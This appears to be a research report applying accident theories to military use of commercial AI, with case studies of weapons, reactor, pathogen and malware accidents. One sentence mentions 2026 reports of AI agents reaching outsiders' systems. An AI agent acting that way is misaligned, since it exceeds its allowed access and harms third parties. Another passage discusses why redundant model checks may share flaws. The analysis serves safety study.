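During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without hurting anyone. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were three of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

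The Patriot often failed to recognise friendly aircraft, a problem that had shown up in training. Testers had also found that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The Army Research Laboratory later set out to study operators' alertness but ended up stressing flaws in the original concept. The crews were inexperienced and trusted the automation too much, but the one that fired on the Tornado had only about a minute to decide. Ding concedes that the loss of the Navy jet fits Perrow's theory better, because Patriot radars working close together had produced false missile tracks that designers would have struggled to predict.

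On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned sharply to port near Singapore and hit the oil tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten American sailors died. About an hour earlier the captain had switched the navigation system to its backup mode, in which several stations could take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and they had only touch screens instead of throttles they could feel.

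The National Transportation Safety Board found that this design made the operators' errors more likely. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The developers had not consulted the Navy's experts on how people use machines, and when the Navy finally surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the watchstanders were also acutely fatigued and badly trained on the system, and the water was crowded. A rested crew using the same screens might well have avoided the tanker.

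The captain's habit of using backup mode fits poorly with high reliability theory, which values experienced people who work around bad procedures. He used backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions, but doing so removed safeguards.

Ding's last case, the 2021 Kabul airlift, is a success. The US Air Force flew more than 120,000 people out of Afghanistan with the help of planning software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run builds programs in short cycles and has users try each version. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it several times within 12 hours, with advice from the people scheduling the aircraft. The program that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006 and still had little contact with users ten years later.

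This shows that the team could repair software quickly. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns one mission and a failure would have sent planes to the wrong place or left them without refuelling. Ding partly acknowledges this, and also doubts that nuclear command software should change so freely.

### What the theories predict for commercial AI

None of these theories was about general-purpose AI, so applying them to a model that a military buys from a commercial developer takes some extrapolation.

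| | Normal accident theory | High reliability theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely source of accidents** | The model interacts with other fast systems in ways nobody foresaw | Crews fail to notice or correct its errors | The developer settled the design without the crews |
| **Best precaution** | Delays, separate systems, or no deployment | Drills, and learning from near-misses | Crews test early versions and developers revise them |
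| **Effect of a second model as a check** | It may share the first one's flaws | It catches some errors | It helps if crews can understand its warnings |
| **Effect of frequent updates** | New interactions | Crews' experience goes out of date | Developers can fix what crews report |

In Ding's view, buying from a technology company could raise or lower the risk of accidents. Commercial firms have more practice than traditional contractors at revising software with its users. But adapting an off-the-shelf product to military operators' feedback may cost too much. A company with many civilian customers will also hear mostly about civilian problems, which are a poor guide to how people use the model in combat.

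High reliability theory is the hardest to apply, because the organisations it is based on had stable technology and nearly complete knowledge of it, and a buyer of a general model has neither. Perrow's theory is less pessimistic than its reputation, because the buyer can choose how tightly coupled the model is by choosing its use. The same model is loosely coupled when it drafts a report for an officer to read the next morning and tightly coupled when it passes targets to a missile battery.

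The theories differ most on updates. The Dhahran failure is a strong argument for patching quickly, while the *McCain* collision is a strong argument for keeping controls that sailors already know. A sensible buyer might test each update with crews before it reaches the ships, and accept that known faults will last a little longer.

They also disagree about whether more checks help. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into steps, runs each step several times and takes the consensus answer. The paper presents this as high reliability theory in practice and equates consensus with deference to expertise. That is a strange reading, because Weick's organisations defer to the person with the relevant expertise even when the majority disagrees.

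Suppose five models vote and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.12% of cases. But if a shared flaw misleads all five in 1% of cases, adding more models with the same flaw can't bring the error rate below 1%. Models with similar training data could easily share a flaw. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, and Leveson and colleagues report that the first seal's failure caused the second to fail. Having a second seal had also made managers more willing to launch in the cold.

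### Accident research on AI

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems, their development and their surroundings as one complex system, prone to rare cascades that are hard to predict. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from past disasters. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons.

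The evidence from the most famous accidents supports Kroll and colleagues. Even *Accidents, Normal* concedes that Chernobyl, *Challenger*, the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were avoidable and not true system accidents. If AI accidents are similar, making sure that people who report faults can get them fixed will matter more than predicting strange interactions.

People may stop reporting faults if nothing bad happens for long enough. Research on *Challenger* described how an organisation can break a safety norm, get away with it, and gradually come to see the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that it is already happening there. The idea fits a developer that waives its own safety test several times and then forgets why it had one. It fits less well where no norm existed, which is often the case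 with a new technology.

Buyers may also be measuring the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that much technical work on AI safety tries to make a model's outputs reliable, while safety depends on the whole system around the model. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, was a spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though every part had worked. Leveson and colleagues explain that its legs gave off a brief, normal signal as they unfolded. The software treated this as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. Conversely, an unreliable weather model need not endanger an aircraft if the crew and procedures can cope with a wrong forecast.

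So a navy can learn little from a model's high test score about whether its ships will be safer. *The Missing Variable* (2025) recommends that investigators of accidents with AI decision aids examine the operators, the technical parts and the organisation that deployed them. The *Vincennes* report left out the contractor, so it seems wise to also examine whoever specified and built the system.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes organising AI agents themselves on the principles of high-reliability organisations. Agents can log near-misses and hand a problem to a specialist. But the evidence for these principles comes from people who had worked for years with one stable technology, and it may not carry over to AI agents.

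### Systems that had no accident

Most of this evidence comes from working backwards from accidents. *Accidents, Normal* describes how investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that blew up and blame those conditions, but nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and didn't blow up. High reliability researchers made the reverse mistake when they picked organisations with good records and credited whatever habits they found there.

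The problem is serious for Ding because the waterfall model was so common. If 90% of military software were built with it, three randomly chosen accidents would all involve waterfall software about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if the method had no effect on safety. Ding chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the two older theories, which guards against picking easy cases but doesn't solve this problem. All the cases are also American.

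Ding's method, which political scientists call process tracing, follows the chain of decisions within each case and does not depend on such a comparison. Jaffe's lost argument and the *McCain* survey are good reasons to believe that particular design choices contributed to particular accidents, but a defence ministry can't use them to estimate how many accidents it would avoid by changing how it buys software.

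To find that out, researchers would need to compare systems that do similar jobs in similar danger, some developed with early help from users and some without. They should classify how each was developed before they learn its accident record, which would avoid the circularity that Perrow admitted to. They would also need to count hours of use, since a ship that rarely leaves port has few chances to collide. The *Vincennes* could be compared with other Aegis ships that tracked unknown aircraft on the same displays and did not fire. Many such cases would shift the explanation away from the missing indicator and toward the crew.

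Comparing the accident rates of the two development methods would take a long time because serious accidents are rare. If a fleet sails for 3,000 ship-years without a serious collision, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 ship-years. Near-misses are more frequent, so researchers could compare them sooner, provided that crews report them equally well under both methods. The US military is now moving Aegis and other major systems to continuous development, so researchers could compare the same system before and after the change.

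For AI, the equivalent would be a record of how often models do a given task, how often they make a dangerous error and how often somebody catches it. Accident reports, including those from 2026 in which AI agents reached outsiders' systems, provide only part of this record. Developers and their customers have the logs of the uneventful runs.

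## Nuclear, biological and space accidents that harmed outsiders

Apart from the passengers on the Iranian airliner, nearly everyone who died in the military accidents described so far served in the armed forces. Five other accidents or probable accidents between 1962 and 1986 did much of their damage to outsiders. A nuclear test disabled satellites, an extinct influenza virus reappeared, a reactor fell on Canada, anthrax drifted over a Soviet city, and a power station contaminated much of Europe. The cases differ in how the harm spread, how long the operators kept quiet, and whether new rules followed.

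### A bomb test in orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii and did more lasting harm in space. The Earth's magnetic field trapped fast electrons from the explosion, which formed an artificial radiation belt around the planet. The belt damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that flew through it.

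The Stimson Center, an American research institute, lists six damaged satellites: four American ones, Britain's Ariel 1 and the Soviet Kosmos 5. Other counts reach seven. The Stimson Center says the bomb's electromagnetic pulse damaged the American communications satellite Telstar, but Telstar was launched the day after the explosion, so the pulse cannot have damaged it. Telstar flew into the radiation that the bomb had left behind.

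American scientists had exploded smaller nuclear weapons in space in 1958 to test whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons they released, and it did. The planners of Starfish Prime therefore had reason to expect a belt of trapped electrons, but they badly underestimated it. A Telstar researcher told Scientific American that the flow of electrons was a hundred times what anyone had predicted. The belt lasted at least ten years, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*. The explosion was deliberate and perhaps reckless, but the damage to other countries' satellites counts as an accident if the planners did not know it would follow.

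Tachyon Publications' *A Cold War Nuclear Bomb Test Fried Satellites*, an extract from a news feature based on British government files, reports that NASA realised almost immediately what the explosion had done to Ariel 1 but did not tell Britain. British officials had to work it out themselves, and their government then kept the file closed for 50 years. Telling them sooner would have prevented some embarrassment, but it would not have saved the satellite because nobody knew how to clear the radiation belt.

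In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Starfish Prime was only part of the reason. President Kennedy already wanted a test ban, and he had approved the American tests under pressure to respond after the Soviet Union broke a three-year moratorium.

### An extinct influenza returns

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating among people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-eastern China, and by the end of the year it had reached the Soviet Union and begun to spread around the world. It mainly infected people under about 25, who had been born too late to have much immunity. The illness was usually mild, and estimates of the death toll vary widely.

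The H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, so this one had most likely spent the intervening years in a freezer. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) consider whether it came from a laboratory accident, a live-vaccine trial, or a deliberate release. They conclude that the evidence cannot settle the question, but they find a vaccine trial, or vaccine development that went wrong, more plausible than a single laboratory accident.

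An outbreak in early 1976 gave laboratories a reason to thaw old H1N1 strains. A different H1N1 virus, from pigs, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the United States launched a national vaccination programme. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, argue that other countries then started their own H1N1 research and that a stored strain escaped. China's leading influenza virologist later disclosed that the Chinese military had run large vaccine studies in 1976. According to Brewminate's *An Accidental Virus Release and the Russian Flu in 1977*, the American microbiologist Peter Palese, who had spoken to that virologist, wrote in 2004 that the trials had exposed several thousand recruits to live virus.

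Experts had warned of the danger at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on 7 April 1976, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. They had heard that investigators outside Western Europe planned live vaccines against the Fort Dix virus, and they urged extreme caution because a vaccine virus might spread.

The genetic evidence fits this account but does not prove it. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the virus had changed by about as much as it would in one year of circulation, which puts its release in 1976. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) note that many, but not all, samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait that researchers select for in live vaccines. They treat a laboratory origin as established, which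 is too confident because the account of the recruits is second-hand and Chinese and Soviet virologists denied any escape.

Whether the outbreak began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial matters for prevention, because better seals and filters would not help if doctors had deliberately given live virus to recruits who then went home. Either origin fits the definition of a spillover accident, as long as nobody meant the virus to reach the public. If the story about the recruits is true, the harm spread from the military to civilians and then from country to country through coughs and sneezes.

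The Soviet Union and China were slow to report the outbreak. Dhawan and colleagues write that the Soviet Union notified the WHO in September 1977, while *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives December. China reported its cases in May 1978, a year after the first ones. Western scientists mostly avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. No government accepted responsibility, and the outbreak led to nothing comparable to the test ban.

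### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet spy satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. On 24 January 1978, four months after its launch, it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

The Japanese space agency's website reproduces Canada's formal complaint in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The Soviet government had not warned Canada that the satellite might land there. On the day it came down, Canadian officials put urgent questions to the Soviet ambassador. He replied that some parts might land near the Aleutian Islands, that any contamination would be slight and local, and that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on the way down. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them enough to kill. The Soviet embassy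 supplied some information about the reactor on 21 March and more on 31 May.

The main phase of the search, which began on the first day, had ended by then. The United States had offered help within minutes of the satellite's re-entry. Radio Canada International (2017) describes months of flights with radiation detectors, followed by a huge ground search for pieces as small as a grain of salt. Civilians found one of the first large pieces by accident. The debris had fallen on what UPI (1981) called a largely barren and unpopulated area, and Canada claimed only the cost of the search and clean-up.

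That cost came to almost C$14 million, of which Canada claimed C$6.04 million. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis, explains that the claim excluded interest and what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability. Canada recovered about half of its claim and a fifth of its costs.

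Canada had an unusual advantage because a 1972 treaty already made states that launch objects into space liable for damage on the ground, whether or not they were at fault. Even so, Canadian lawyers had to argue that contaminated wilderness was "damage to property" and that the search had been necessary to limit the harm. Canada also proposed new rules at the United Nations for nuclear power in space, and in 1992 the General Assembly adopted non-binding principles.

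### Anthrax downwind of Compound 19

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The Soviet explanation was plausible because the region had a long history of anthrax in animals. For years, no independent scientist could visit the city to check it.

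*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how a team investigated the outbreak in 1992 and 1993. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team worked from pathologists' notes, gravestones, interviews with relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. They then mapped where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979.

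Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts investigators could establish, 60 had worked, lived or trained in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The evidence points to a release on Monday 2 April. Five of the patients were army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it, starting that day. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, local airport records show the wind blowing along the line of cases only on 2 April, when it did so for most of the day. It rarely blew that way again that month. Dhawan and colleagues date the release to 3 or 4 April, based on genetic studies, but the wind is better evidence.

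The head of a Russian committee on disarmament doubted that the facility was the source, and one objection was that most of the cases would then have been right beside it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people at lower doses. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. They could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. Even so, bad meat seems an unlikely cause, because the locations of the cases matched one day's wind and autopsies had separately shown that the victims inhaled the bacteria.

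Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, but did not learn why. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and noticed the mistake soon afterwards. He added that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the rest of the city. That seems far too high for a release of this size. About 1 to 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud fell ill. The same rate across the city's 1.2 million people would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow cloud would have missed most residents.

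Secrecy probably increased the death toll. Doctors confirmed on 11 April that the disease was anthrax, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the team's case list. Health workers then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated some 47,000 people, but they also put effort into burning meat and putting up posters about it. Most patients fell ill more than a week after inhaling the spores, so a warning from the army on 2 or 3 April would have allowed the city's doctors to hand out antibiotics before most victims had symptoms.

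In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that military work had caused the outbreak. The Soviet Union had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, but secretly expanded its programme, as Infection Control Today notes. A new rule would therefore not have filled the gap.

### Chernobyl

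Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across most of Europe. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the contamination, and Swedish officials asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months, and estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely.

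After that the Soviet government became more open. On 9 May it told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would share information. In August the IAEA brought experts together in Vienna to hear the Soviet account, and in September states adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents.

The Soviet delegation in Vienna mostly blamed the operators. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the reactor's drawbacks into a disaster, and the IAEA's safety advisers accepted this. The Soviets did admit some design faults, as the Los Angeles Times reported that August in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Six years later the advisers revised their view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which puts much more weight on the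 design.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water carries heat away from the fuel and absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Water absorbs fewer neutrons when it boils into steam, so in some conditions the reaction would speed up, make more heat and boil more water. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods into the core, but the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

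On the night of the accident, the staff were testing the turbine with the reactor at low power and nearly all the control rods raised. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it was driving, and more water turned to steam. Then somebody triggered the emergency shutdown, which began lowering the rods. The IAEA's advisers thought the shutdown may well have been the decisive step in the accident.

The operators had broken one important rule, which required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. But they thought the rule was meant to keep the power even, and the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. Some of the violations reported in 1986 were not violations; no regulation had forbidden running the reactor at such low power, for instance.

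Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, went further in a reply that Nuclear Engineering International published. He wrote that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid, "there is only one answer – to prohibit operation". Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to blame the designers, but the advisers' description of the reactor largely supports him on this point.

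### Did the designers put performance before safety?

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that the RBMK reactor "seems to have been designed with efficiency over safety in mind". Trager uses it to illustrate the safety-performance trade-off, in which building a more capable technology, or building it sooner, also makes a disaster more likely, and expects AI developers to face the same trade-off.

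The fuel is the best evidence for this claim. A new RBMK started with extra neutron absorbers fixed in the core, which kept the effect of steam under control. As the fuel burned, the designers allowed operators to remove the absorbers and leave the fuel in longer. This got more energy out of the fuel but made the reaction much more likely to speed up when water boiled. The advisers describe a safer alternative of using more highly enriched fuel and keeping the absorbers in. The weak containment may be another example. The space around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels, but steam from more than that would lift its 2,000-tonne lid. A stronger structure would presumably have cost more, although the advisers do not give cost as the reason.

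Even with the fuel, the designers may not have realised what they were giving up. Their documents stated that extra steam would slow the reaction in normal operation, but calculations made after the accident showed the opposite. Someone would have had to correct the designers' calculation before asking them to justify the trade-off.

The control rods do not fit Trager's claim well, because the failure to fix them looks more like neglect than a choice of efficiency over safety. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered in 1983 that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but did not make them. He also intended to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but apparently everyone forgot. Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Engineers modified the rods after the accident,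 and it is not obvious that doing so earlier would have reduced performance much.

Trager's claim about trade-offs therefore holds for the fuel, may hold for the containment, and barely holds for the rods. Trager also says that these trade-offs often come from competition in which speed is essential. Chernobyl is weak evidence for that, because the Soviet power industry had production targets but no rival to beat to market.

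### How often pathogens escape

Famous accidents are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. Laboratory data are better, though still not good. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports. They found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural mistakes accounted for 69% of the infections.

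Some of the 309 were probably outsiders. In the largest outbreak, 109 people connected with teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states caught salmonella. They included children who lived with a student or laboratory worker, but the original reports did not count families separately from staff.

Dhawan and colleagues found 70 accidental pathogen leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the community and 29 killed at least one person. The shares for all leaks are surely lower, because leaks that make people in the community ill are much more likely to be recorded.

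The harm also varies widely between accidents. In 2004 a student at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS and passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five others. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged drain at Pirbright in England and reached nearby farms. People at the site had known about the damage, and the outbreak cost about £200 million. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released brucella bacteria in its waste gas. More than 10,500 people tested positive, over 30 times the number of laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues found across two decades.

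Some escapes harm nobody, through luck or a quick response. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries discovered that a routine set of test samples contained H2N2 influenza, which had not circulated since 1968. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) reports that the mailing list for the samples included more than 6,000 laboratories. It records no infections, but people born after 1968 would have had no immunity to the virus.

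All of these counts are too low. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 accidents and attacks involving especially dangerous pathogens, and only three of them had appeared in an earlier review of the medical literature. They point out that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing their funding, and governments fear embarrassment. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) states that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review and China for 11. This gap probably has more to do with how much each country publishes than with how careless its laboratories are.

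Canadian data give a rough idea of how many cases go unpublished, because Canada has required laboratories to report since 2015. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues, relying on public sources, found three infected people in Canada in almost 22 years. The yearly rate under mandatory reporting was about 11 times as high. The numbers are too small to apply that ratio to other countries, but they suggest that published cases are a small fraction of the total.

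Canada is also one of the few countries that can calculate a rate of laboratory exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier et al., 2023) counted 40 incidents in which people were exposed to a pathogen or toxin, or 3.8 for every 100 licences, and reported only two suspected infections.

### What made the difference

| | Who ran it | Boundary crossed | Path | Who bore the harm | Operator's silence | What followed |
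|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starfish Prime** | US government | Both | Radiation trapped in orbit | Satellite owners | NASA did not tell Britain why its satellite failed | Test ban in 1963, for several reasons |
| **1977 influenza** | Unknown, perhaps the Chinese military | National, perhaps both | Person to person | Mostly young people | Nobody has accepted responsibility | No comparable rule |
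| **Cosmos 954** | Soviet government | Both | Falling debris | Canada's government | No warning, and partial answers after two to four months | Payment in 1981, UN principles in 1992 |
| **Sverdlovsk** | Soviet military | Military to civilian | Wind | Residents and farmers | 13 years | Compensation for families in 1992 |
| **Chernobyl** | Soviet power industry | National | Wind | Plant staff, residents, much of Europe | Two days | Notification treaty in 1986 |

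Withholding information did the most harm where outsiders could have acted on a warning. At Sverdlovsk, a treatment existed and a delay of days made a difference. After Chernobyl, two days' notice would have let people in the path of the cloud keep children indoors and away from fresh milk. Canada began searching without Soviet help, but with better answers the searchers would have known what to look for. Britain could not have protected Ariel 1 even with a warning.

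How long the silence lasted depended largely on what foreigners could detect for themselves. Radioactive dust set off instruments in Sweden, and fragments of Cosmos 954 landed in Canada, one of them with Cyrillic lettering. The anthrax never left the Soviet Union, so foreign scientists could not prove anything until they were allowed into the country. The influenza virus spread worldwide, but nothing about it showed which freezer it had come from.

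Dual use only partly explains these accidents. The satellites were harmed because a weapons test took place in the orbit they used. The RBMK design came from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, but Unit 4 was producing electricity and failed for reasons unrelated to the military. Dual use mattered most at Sverdlovsk, where it helped the cover-up. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine, and because vaccine makers also grow anthrax, outsiders could not easily refute them.

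International rules or payments followed the three nuclear accidents but neither of the biological ones. One explanation is that states could trace the radiation to its source, which made denial pointless. Another is that the nuclear powers had already negotiated with each other about tests, reactors and satellites, and so had treaties and an agency to build on. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well, since there are only five cases.

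## State hacking tools and faulty software that spread worldwide

Unlike the anthrax cloud over Sverdlovsk, which thinned as it drifted, software does not weaken with distance. Each copy of a program works as well as the first and costs almost nothing to make. Malware can also spread faster than influenza, which copies itself too but takes days to get from one person to the next. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes.

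Borders also matter little, because people in most countries use the same products. A program that breaks into a Windows computer in Leeds will also break into one in Moscow if neither owner has fixed the flaw. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, argued in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) that the damage from WannaCry in each country depended on how good the victims' defences were, not on whom the attackers meant to hit.

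A stolen hacking tool is also ready to use, whereas someone who steals a missile blueprint still has to build the missile.

### How a spy agency's tool reached British hospitals

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, had an exploit called EternalBlue, a program that took advantage of a flaw in some versions of Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report published in the Daily Herald. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared it to fishing with dynamite. Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw because it was so dangerous, but the agency kept it secret.

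In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first batch of stolen NSA tools. Former officials said these were identical to tools that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had allegedly taken, but it was unclear how the group had got them. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft that someone had stolen the agency's EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, as its president Brad Smith wrote in Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. Because they released the working exploit and not just a description of the flaw, even a novice could do damage with it.

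On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry combined EternalBlue with code that let it spread between computers on its own. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries, and the White House later put the number of countries at over 150. WannaCry disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), according to Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds*, and 595 family doctors' practices also reported infections. Hospitals turned patients away, although the NHS was not a specific target. Other victims included Russia's Interior Ministry, tax offices in Brazil and, as The Hill's *WH* reported, the delivery company FedEx and the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica.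 On the evening of 12 May a security researcher found and activated a kill switch in the program.

In December the United States blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack. Bossert wrote that the attack had "cost billions" (quoted in Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber*, 2017). The attackers probably earned little, because victims soon learned that paying did not unlock their files.

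### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses use to send tax data to the government, and hidden a backdoor in its updates. NotPetya looked like ransomware but left computers unusable, and most victims could not recover their files. Cybersecurity Dive links the attack to EternalBlue, the hacking tool the NSA lost. But the attackers got into Ukrainian networks through M.E.Doc, so the lost tool can explain only part of how far NotPetya spread from there.

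The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility and called the accusations part of a "Russophobic" campaign, according to VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack*. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks, but the charges have not gone to trial.

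Estimates of the losses from NotPetya differ widely. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports nearly $1 billion in combined losses for a large American drug manufacturer, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express, and the Pennsylvania hospital network Heritage Valley. The snack maker Mondelēz claimed over $100 million from its insurer for damage to 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* referred to billions of dollars in losses worldwide, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cited estimates as high as $10 billion.

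The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The losses just listed for individual companies come to about $1.4 billion, presumably almost all outside Ukraine. If those losses were the other 20%, Ukraine would have lost about $5.6 billion. This is possible, but ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money.

Some of the harm was not financial. Heritage Valley lost its systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week. The New Jersey court noted that there was no evidence of injury or death.

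| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Until early 2017 | The NSA uses EternalBlue and keeps the flaw secret | Deliberate choice that left others exposed |
| Unknown | Somebody takes the tool | Theft by the taker, accident by the NSA |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish it | Deliberate release |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry locks computers worldwide | Intended attack |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya wrecks computers in Ukraine | Intended attack |
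| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads to dozens of other countries | Probably a spillover accident |

All of WannaCry's victims were bystanders to the NSA's loss of its hacking tool, though it is hard to call any of them a bystander to the attack itself, which had no particular target. The United States was relatively lightly affected. Its military and many other American institutions had replaced the most vulnerable software during the years when the NSA was using the exploit.

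### Where the NotPetya attack ended

NotPetya's harm outside Ukraine counts as a spillover accident only if the attackers neither intended it nor knew it would follow. The best evidence that it was an accident is that NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. If the Russian military was responsible, it had no obvious reason to harm them.

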